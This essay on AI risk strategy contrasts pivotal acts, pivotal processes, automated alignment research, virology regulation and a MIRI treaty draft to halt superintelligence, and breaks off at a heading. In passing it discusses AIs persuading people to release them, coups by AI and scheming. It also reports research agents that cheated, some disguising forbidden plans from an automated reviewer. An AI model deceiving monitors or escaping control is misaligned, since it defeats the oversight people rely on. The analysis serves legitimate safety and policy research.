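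The replies raised several difficulties. An AI that could design working nanotechnology would probably also be superhuman at hacking, and would be able to model the people in charge of it. Persuading people to let an AI out of confinement looks easier than solving alignment, and Yudkowsky has reportedly done it in role-play. A design for an aligned AI also has to withstand attack, so the textbook's author would need expert knowledge of how systems get subverted. The original commenter answered that people can be excellent at computer security without the social skill to deceive anybody, but nobody knows whether this would also be true of such a model.

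One reply was more damaging because it challenged the idea that experts could check the book. According to this reply, most alignment work involves puzzling over how agents behave when they build other agents, and finding a promising way to approach that question, rather than proving hard theorems. Experts can check a proof line by line, but they have no similar procedure for checking whether a theorem describes the AI they are about to switch on.

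Comparing several textbooks helps less than it seems to, even if the model is honest. Suppose each book has a 10% chance of containing a certain fatal mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten books all contain it is one in ten billion. If the mistake comes from an assumption the model absorbed in training, all ten may contain it, and the chance that they do is still 10%.

A perfect textbook wouldn't stop careless developers either. They would have to read it, and then either find it easy enough to follow willingly or be forced to follow it. The textbook is therefore better seen as a contribution to a pivotal process than as a pivotal act, and it is close to the first thing Christiano wants from aligned AI.

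### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agrees that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that once AI has large effects on the world, it will probably take years, and might take months, to make the world unrecognisable. He also calls refraining from building powerful AI a difficult policy problem, and says Covid-19 lowered his confidence that humanity rises to such challenges.

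But Christiano thinks the notion of a pivotal act is misguided. He writes that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for the risk to fall a great deal. He says aligned AIs could reduce it by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and by using up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. If aligned AIs already do most of the profitable online work and have found most of the weaknesses in the world's software, a rogue AI has fewer ways to make money or steal computing power.

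In a separate discussion he described a world in which this had worked. Aligned AIs would run factories, write software and manage armies about as well as unaligned ones could, so people could hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. The aligned AIs would also help laboratories negotiate and enforce agreements, and help governments make policy and respond to new dangers. He summarized a good outcome as "like humans but faster". His technical goal is therefore *competitive alignment*, which means building safe AIs that are about as useful as unsafe ones.

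The third mechanism also works against unilateral acts. A commenter pointed out that when the most powerful AIs arrive in a world already run by slightly weaker ones, the free energy (unexploited opportunities to gain an advantage) will be gone for everybody. A laboratory hoping to take the world by surprise would then find it as hard as a rogue AI would.

All this depends on AI becoming very useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Christiano expects AIs to start generating ideas, finding flaws in them and proposing changes, at first in a small way, well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time they can double it, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He expects AIs to improve AI as people do, through ordinary research and development, so he doesn't think an AI suddenly crosses a threshold where it can improve itself.

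He once went further and wrote that speed and low cost would probably let AIs make human work on alignment obsolete while the AIs were still subhuman in many important ways. When a reader questioned this in the comments, he agreed that it was wrong. He still thought the AIs' contribution might be large compared with the human one, but that people would have things to add. Evidence from 2026 can partly test this more modest prediction.

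### World government from a laboratory or from politics

Christiano's other objection is political. He argues that the "overwhelming hard power" a laboratory would need to restrict everyone's computers would also let it dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly states would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over in secret. In the separate discussion, he said people at MIRI seemed to think a strong world government was more likely to come from a laboratory taking over than from gradual political change or conflict between states. He disagreed, and complained that nobody had argued for the claim or acknowledged how surprising it was.

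A commenter replied that he found Christiano's claims surprising, and that Christiano hadn't acknowledged how surprising they were either. He had a point, since neither side gave a detailed account of how states would behave. In his June reply, Christiano concedes that the necessary change in policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks its probability is still much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival. A laboratory's rescue of the world is one way of surviving, so by Yudkowsky's estimate it can't be more likely than survival as a whole. Yudkowsky could answer that his estimate already includes rescue by politicians, and that Christiano is more hopeful about them.

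Bensinger thought the disagreement lay elsewhere. He argued that even if, five years after the invention of AGI, people could align AGIs as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, they would still have to carry out a pivotal act immediately or die, because equal strength isn't enough when the attacker has the advantage. For instance, an engineered virus might spread around the world in weeks while the defenders' vaccine was still in trials, even if equally capable AIs had designed both. He summed up Christiano's position as a hope that none of the misaligned systems would happen to find a way to kill everyone.

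Christiano replied that one could say the same of terrorists, who also "just happen not to" have found a way. He expects attack to get easier gradually, and people to respond by developing defences, restricting particular technologies by law and treaty, and eventually perhaps forming a strong world government. He also objected to counting in calendar years. If AIs speed up research and everything else, the first five years after they arrive could contain as much thinking and acting as many centuries do now, and the AIs of that time could deal with the problem better than we can.

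Measuring time by the amount of thinking makes sense for software and mathematics, but less so for vaccine trials, chip factories, or treaties that a parliament wants to debate itself. Christiano would like AIs to help with government too, but voters may not want laws made at machine speed. If the dangerous technology is mostly software and the defence is mostly physical or political, only the attackers benefit from the extra centuries of thinking.

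Another commenter traced the dispute to takeoff speed. If a single AI can quickly gain enormous power over the world, by improving itself or seizing computers, then aligned AIs that were its equals last month won't be able to stop it. They might be able to if progress is slower. This matches the two assumptions about dominance in Section 1, since Christiano's process suits a world where a human-level collective is both the main danger and the main defence.

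### Alignment research by AI agents

By 2026, AI companies were testing whether AIs can do alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that already help build their successors could help alignment researchers as much. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported the largest experiment so far, which they ran at Anthropic.

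They chose ten familiar failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, to make the failure less frequent. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single GPU, checked its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results with one another. They weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method was disqualified if the trained model became significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

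The score measured how much of the gap to perfection a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests of the same failure using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one result doesn't improve, so the agents had to improve on all the tests at once. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

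As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

The comparison is unfair to the human researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each researcher submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts and so includes some luck. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's ideas. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea, according to the same summary.

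A second experiment is closer to what Christiano needs, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best attempt closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on an index combining many capability tests. It had also been searching for a high score on the same kind of audit used for the comparison, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

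All these figures are self-reported. The code for the experiments on small models is public, so outsiders can try to repeat them, but they can't repeat the work on an unreleased version of Opus 4.8. The report first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the results better because the agents were good at fixing problems that somebody had already identified and learned to measure.

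### Two rejected papers

Research without a score to improve went much worse. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the central questions of two papers that teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives unexpected kinds of data. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional GPU time and internet access. Members of the teams behind the papers then reviewed what it wrote.

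| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing GPU servers and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the human authors' own early ideas, but the agents gave up on them too quickly. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. In the other project, it considered six approaches, dropped all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

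The agents also had AI reviewers, which often made the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw similar failures, except that this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

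Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the main investigators are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and they disclose this. But the scores weren't close to acceptance, and the team's collaborators had been too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

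Both studies relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ more because of the task than the model. The model beat experienced researchers' untested ideas when it had a score to improve, but failed when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. The textbook by ten mathematicians would require that kind of decision. Both results fit Christiano's expectation that AIs would first help "in a small way", although newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

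### Mistakes that reviewers miss

The rejected papers were at least easy to recognise as bad, which fits Christiano's view that checking research is much easier than doing it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AIs could produce research that looks good but is wrong, even if they aren't secretly trying to sabotage anything.

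Bowkis and colleagues start from a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. Someone eventually has to combine all the research into one estimate of how likely the new AI is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. Researchers can't test this directly by putting the AI in a position to do great harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically unreliable on such questions.

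People make these mistakes too, but the paper argues that an AI's would be harder to catch. If developers train AIs to produce work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. AIs may also make mistakes that nobody looks for because no person would make them. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, which makes comparing ten textbooks a weaker check. Sciences usually recover from errors because later experiments expose them, but here an error might not come to light until a misaligned AI has been released.

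This argument does not rest on measurements, and it would be weaker if researchers found a good way to break the hard judgements into parts that people can check. But the experiment at Anthropic is a mild example. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had only rerun an unchanged method to try to get a better score by luck. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of this affected the reported methods, and the monitor had access to the agents' reasoning, which often described what they were doing. Anthropic warns that future models may be harder to monitor.

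### The same labour speeds up capabilities

AI companies use their models for much more than alignment research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

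OpenAI said in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, a trade publication, over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

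Neither figure measures how much faster research is going or separates work on safety from work on making models more capable. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the research would finish about 1.35 times as fast, assuming the parts have to be done one after another. Both figures fit the two studies, since Opus 4.8 worked roughly like an intern with well-defined tasks in the first and failed to go beyond that level in the second.

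In 2022 a sceptical reader asked Christiano why better AI tools wouldn't just bring a misaligned AI sooner. Christiano answered that AI could automate both his job and the jobs of people working on capabilities. He said his position didn't require AI to help alignment more than capabilities, only that aligned AI speed up good developments as much as dangerous ones.

Speeding up alignment research and AI development equally preserves the order in which they finish but shortens the time between them. Suppose that at today's pace alignment would take eight years to solve and world-destroying AI would take ten years to build. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment still comes first, but the margin shrinks from two years to about ten weeks. In that time, laboratories would have to adopt the solution and governments would have to deal with anyone who refused.

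Capabilities research may well speed up more than alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities research has tight feedback loops, because developers can train a model, test it and adjust the training. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and detecting them may take many such runs. If alignment research in the example became only five times as fast while capabilities research became ten times as fast, the dangerous AI would arrive about seven months before the solution. Christiano's process would then need somebody to hold capabilities back. Aligned AIs can help with this, but they can't do it without the agreement of the companies and governments that control the computers.

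## Gain-of-function research as a test of whether regulation comes in time

People who doubt that governments would restrain a dangerous technology in time often point to gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe a new property or strengthens an existing one. Much of it is harmless, but people dispute experiments that make a dangerous microbe spread more easily, cause worse disease, or resist vaccines and drugs. In 2011 the public learned that two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The teams wanted to find out which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape, or that somebody would copy the work.

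In 2022 John Wentworth cited gain-of-function research as evidence against Critch's hope that laboratories could win over outsiders by demonstrating what their AI can do. He wrote that governments had plenty of proposals for regulating the research and had seen plenty of frightening results, yet the world hadn't banned it. He asked how demonstrations of AI would lead the same governments to jointly prevent dangerous AI. He thought AI would be harder to regulate, since everybody knows what a plague looks like and no huge industry depends on making viruses more dangerous.

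Yudkowsky's suggestion that Critch practise by getting gain-of-function research banned relies on the same comparison. Another reader had heard of vague plans to seek a ban but recalled, without being sure, that leading biosecurity experts weren't very interested because they saw easier ways to make progress. If so, there was no ban partly because few of the people best placed to campaign for one were doing so.

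### Fifteen years of American policy

The United States matters most here because its National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. The US government responded to the bird flu experiments within months. In March 2012 it told agencies to review work on a short list of pathogens, and in 2014 it gave universities similar duties.

The US government went further after several accidents in the summer of 2014, when staff at one federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax and workers at another site found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In December 2017, the government lifted the pause and began reviewing such projects individually, so that agencies could fund the ones that passed.

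A broader policy followed in 2024. It was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, but that month President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. According to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, it also directed the White House science office to end funding for such work in countries of concern, such as China. New rules were due within a few months, but Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without any by mid-September and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virology.

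The U.S. government issued the rules ten months later, in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH's director called them the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

| Date | What the US government did | Years since the 2011 alarm |
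|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Began reviewing research on listed pathogens | Under 1 |
| October 2014 | Paused new funding for some flu, SARS and MERS experiments | 3 |
| December 2017 | Lifted the pause and began case-by-case review | 6 |
| May 2024 | Published a broader policy, to start a year later | 13 |
| May 2025 | Suspended funding again and ordered a new policy | 14 |
| July 2026 | Prohibited federal funding outright | 15 |

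The prohibition covers experiments that aim at, achieve or seriously risk one of seven outcomes, if the result could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful or easier to transmit, changing which hosts it infects, weakening the protection a vaccine gives, and recreating an extinct microbe. Scientists must first judge whether the prohibition covers their own proposals and certify their answer in writing. If it might cover a project, their institution weighs the project's risks and benefits, and a national review body then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency. Scientists who find that their work may fall under the prohibition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their federal funding and remain ineligible for it for up to five years.

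Much of this system was not yet in place in late 2026. Agencies had until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, but as of early December they don't appear to have announced either. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels. Meanwhile, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects it has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused. So the government is withholding money from suspect projects but can't yet determine which are forbidden and which a review would allow.

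Counting from 2011, the first rule took less than a year, the first real stop three years and the explicit prohibition almost fifteen. Enforcement as the policy describes it will take longer. These times depend on which event is treated as the first warning. In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson starts with the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus in 2005, which would mean the prohibition took 21 years. Counting from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, it took six and a half.

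The record is partly encouraging for Critch. In 2014 the government paused funding about four months after the accidents, so it can act quickly when it controls the money. But it later lifted the pause, and a later administration could also replace the present ban, because the ban is an executive policy.

### What the ban leaves out

The ban applies only to federal funding. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. Institutions that accept no federal funds are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent safeguards, and the government may consider a failure to do so when they next apply for funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no general federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety.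 The main exception is a programme that controls who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous microbes and toxins.

Other major countries license this research rather than ban it. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval for medium-risk and high-risk work. In Britain, laboratories need the safety regulator's consent before they work with the most hazardous genetically modified microbes. In 2012, the Dutch government used export law to make the leader of the country's bird flu team apply for a licence before publishing his results. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop such weapons but allows peaceful research. The American policy encourages a worldwide end to dangerous gain-of-function work, but the only penalty for continuing is the loss of American funding.

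The process has still not met the standard Wentworth set in 2022, which was a worldwide ban. One large country has stopped funding the research, but anyone with other funding can often continue.

### Why the ban took so long

People knew the main danger about as well in 2012 as in 2025, so if demonstrations moved governments, the ban should have come soon after the ferret experiments. Instead, it came after a pandemic and a change of government. Wain-Hobson, who has campaigned for such a ban and calls the new policy excellent, writes that "it took a new team at the NIH" for things to change.

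The pandemic was a poor demonstration because people still disagree about what it showed. Some officials suspect that the Covid-19 virus escaped from a laboratory. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) argues that the evidence for a natural origin has kept growing and that no scientific evidence for a leak has emerged. The dispute has become partisan. In November 2026, NIH's director was still asking *Nature* to investigate who wrote a 2020 paper that favoured a natural origin.

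Experts also disagree about whether the ban is a good idea. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease specialists warn the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks. Wain-Hobson replies by asking for one example of dangerous gain-of-function work that has helped anyone develop a test, drug or vaccine.

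This weakens Wentworth's objection a little. He treats the lack of a ban as a failure to act on an obvious danger, but many of the scientists governments consulted thought the research would save lives. This doesn't help Critch's case much, though, because AI researchers disagree about the dangers of their own work at least as much as virologists do, and a government that waits for the experts to agree may wait a long time.

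### Whether AI would be harder or easier

AI is harder to regulate than gain-of-function research because more money is at stake. Virologists who do that research get papers and grants, while AI companies have customers, investors and the prospect of enormous profits. In 2014 the American government halted virologists' projects by refusing to pay for them, but it can't stop AI companies that way because they raise their own money. It would need a law that binds private researchers, and it hasn't managed to pass one even for research on viruses.

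Wentworth's other reason is that the most serious problems in AI are hard to notice. Researchers can measure whether a virus spreads between ferrets, and a sceptic can look at the sick animals. But if an AI behaved well because it knew that people were testing it, the sceptic would see no sign of a problem. Critch's demonstrations would therefore work better for dangers such as hacking, where the AI either gets in or doesn't, than for hidden aims.

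Another reader suggested that states may be more willing to regulate AI than gain-of-function research, because states act to preserve themselves. In his view, gain-of-function research threatens individual people but doesn't much threaten states, whereas a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself. Someone answered that Covid-19 had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease would do much worse. That is true, but a pandemic doesn't replace a government with a rival, and officials can always hope that the next one will have a natural origin.

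The harder problem with this argument is that the demonstration would leave little time to act on it. An AI that can convincingly show it could overthrow a government must already be close to the dominance threshold. Weaker demonstrations would come earlier but frighten states less. A government might also respond by trying to own the AI instead of banning it.

Chips are a better reason for optimism. Many laboratories can alter a virus with equipment they also need for ordinary medicine, but training the most capable AI takes very large numbers of advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and by September 2023 Japan and the Netherlands had restricted equipment exports too. These restrictions took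 eleven months to put in place, compared with fifteen years for the ban on funding dangerous virology.

However, those governments were restricting a rival, which is much easier to agree on than restricting themselves. Chip controls also do little about chips that developers already own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous AI would need. One commenter doubted that a campaign in the United States could shut down state-sponsored AI research in China, and thought a ban on gain-of-function research would face the same obstacle.

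### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the usual example of a quick international agreement. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Two dozen governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989.

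The Montreal Protocol was signed 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole and entered into force another 15 and a half months later. But the signatures came 13 years after the first warning, nearly as long as the American ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function work took. The protocol looks quick partly because people start counting from the discovery of the hole, when the science was already a decade old and countries had already agreed on a convention to which limits could be added.

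Several circumstances helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986 because it expected to sell the substitutes. The first version only required rich countries to halve their consumption by 1998, and poorer countries got ten extra years. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. Once the system worked, governments tightened it. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They had signed the original text before scientists confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole.

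AI also has a concentrated supply chain, but it doesn't yet have a substitute. A refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold, whereas nobody can offer AI companies a system that is as useful as the most powerful AI and known to be safe. Christiano's competitive alignment is meant to provide one, and if it worked, companies would have to give up much less under a treaty.

The ozone layer can also withstand some cheating. Factories in eastern China secretly produced a banned CFC for several years in the 2010s, until monitoring stations detected the extra gas and the authorities closed the factories. The cheating delayed the ozone layer's recovery slightly. A single developer who cheated on an AI treaty for several years might do irreparable harm, so cheating would have to be detected much sooner.

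### How far the comparison goes

Wentworth picked a case in which regulation was slow, just as defenders of treaties pick the Montreal Protocol because it was fast. These two cases don't establish how likely governments are to stop dangerous AI. But gain-of-function research does refute the simple version of Critch's hope, in which outsiders see a frightening result and regulation follows. The ferret experiments produced such a result, and the first real stop came only three years later, after several unrelated accidents.

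Fifteen years of American virology policy offer no evidence about whether a unilateral act would go better than regulation. One reader of the exchange pointed out that Wentworth and Critch were partly answering different questions. Wentworth says that regulating AI may be very hard, while Critch says that a laboratory planning to act alone frightens everyone else. Someone could accept both claims and conclude that regulation is necessary though difficult. Wentworth's comparison counts against that conclusion only if acting alone is more likely to succeed.

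The two histories are more useful for showing what a pivotal process would need to have in place before the warning comes. In 1987 governments had a convention to build on, a short list of producers and an industry that could accept the limits. Virology had none of these in 2011. Even 28 months might be too slow for AI, depending on how long before the dangerous systems the warning comes.

A year after his challenge, Wentworth wrote that he should probably "lose at least some Bayes points", meaning that events had counted against his prediction. Governments still hadn't banned AI capabilities research and he didn't expect them to, but he thought they had come marginally closer to stopping it.

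## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

Like Wentworth, MIRI became more hopeful about governments in 2023. In 2022, Yudkowsky had argued that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the danger. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), writes that until 2023 the institute had much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", which presumably means something like a pivotal act. He explains that MIRI now tries to persuade the major governments to agree on a halt instead.

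### Why MIRI turned to governments

Part of the reason is that MIRI had lost hope of solving alignment in time. By the end of 2020 its leaders thought the research programme they had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and they spent the next two years looking for better plans. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected.

Meanwhile, people outside the field took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum there by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

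Bourgon still writes that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knows of seems even less likely to work. Wentworth, who had thought the unilateral route far more promising, had asked Critch for this kind of comparison. MIRI gives no numbers for its judgement either. One of Bourgon's colleagues disagreed in a footnote and expected more from influencing decision-makers in the laboratories than from regulation over the next one to three years.

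In an article that TIME published on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky was now calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, under an international agreement that governments would enforce. His view of the danger had not changed. He compared a hostile AI to an alien civilisation "thinking at millions of times human speeds" and repeated his scenario in which an AI orders proteins by email.

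MIRI's later documents are more emphatic. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) says that MIRI aims to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. That December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspend the research. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's central claim, as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, is that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

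The book's website offers *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* because people, including members of Congress, asked what legislation would help. Two months after the book came out, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains fifteen articles with commentary and presents its numbers as best guesses.

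### How the halt would work

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI so much more capable than people that it could work out how to destroy humanity and then do it. This places superintelligence at the dominance threshold, at least for a single superhuman system. Since nobody can tell in advance how capable a new AI will be, the draft limits the computing used to train it:

| Term in the draft | Threshold | Rule |
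|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train an AI with more than this |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may use more than this on further training of an existing AI |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Anyone using more than this needs approval and accepts monitoring |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep the chips in a monitored facility |

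An H100 is one of Nvidia's AI chips, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The Strict Threshold is a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and 1/500 of the estimate in Section 3 for the largest recent runs. Scher and colleagues set it this low to leave a margin of safety.

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the thresholds. Within 120 days, each member would have to find all its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and give the technical body a list. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The technical body would also monitor chip factories. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.

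Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a job to see whether the owner had described it truthfully. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training an AI requires much faster connections than running one. If they couldn't verify what a facility's chips were doing, its owner would have to switch them off. Training above the Monitored Threshold would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

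Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or allows people to train large models outside monitored facilities. Medical and other specialised AI could continue. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers, with asylum if necessary. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers, which would make compliance easier to check.

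A member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council must approve it unanimously. While the United States and China are the Council's only members, each can veto an inspection of its own territory, although a veto would look suspicious. Each would therefore have to rely partly on its own intelligence services, as the draft expects.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. A single AI project might then go ahead under worldwide monitoring. In the LessWrong discussion of *An International Agreement*, a commenter answered the complaint that the treaty has no exit plan by saying that the governing body could decide on an exit once developers produced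 credible evidence of safety. That is reasonable, but either superpower could use its veto to prolong the halt indefinitely.

### Deterrence between rival states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way for states to restrain one another without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack. A state that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project, covertly or, at the extreme, by force.

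The threat is credible because rivals have a reason to act whether the state keeps control of its superintelligence and can dictate to everyone else, or loses control and puts everyone in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues use this argument against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which would in effect be a unilateral pivotal act by a state. They point out that China could see the site by satellite and wouldn't wait passively for the result. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and a treaty nobody can verify or enforce would be worthless.

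MIRI's draft includes verification and force, so it avoids the last objection better than a voluntary pause would. The two proposals also share some practical measures. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to know where advanced chips are and to be open about their data centres, so that nobody attacks because of a misunderstanding.

In Critch's terms, deterrence falls between an act and a process. Like a process, it involves several states over many years, and no single step ends the danger. But one state can disable a project alone, without the consent of those running it. MIRI's treaty is closer to a process, since its members agree to the rules and build up the system together. It could also serve as the "multilateral pivotal act" that some of Critch's readers had in mind.

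*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but more likely to slow AI progress than to halt it permanently. States would target their rivals' most advanced projects, so less advanced ones would continue. The threats could also lead to war. If projects became very hard to disrupt by other means, the only deterrent left would be the threat of an armed attack, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence therefore seems more useful for gaining time to negotiate than as a permanent arrangement.

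### Better algorithms and hidden chips

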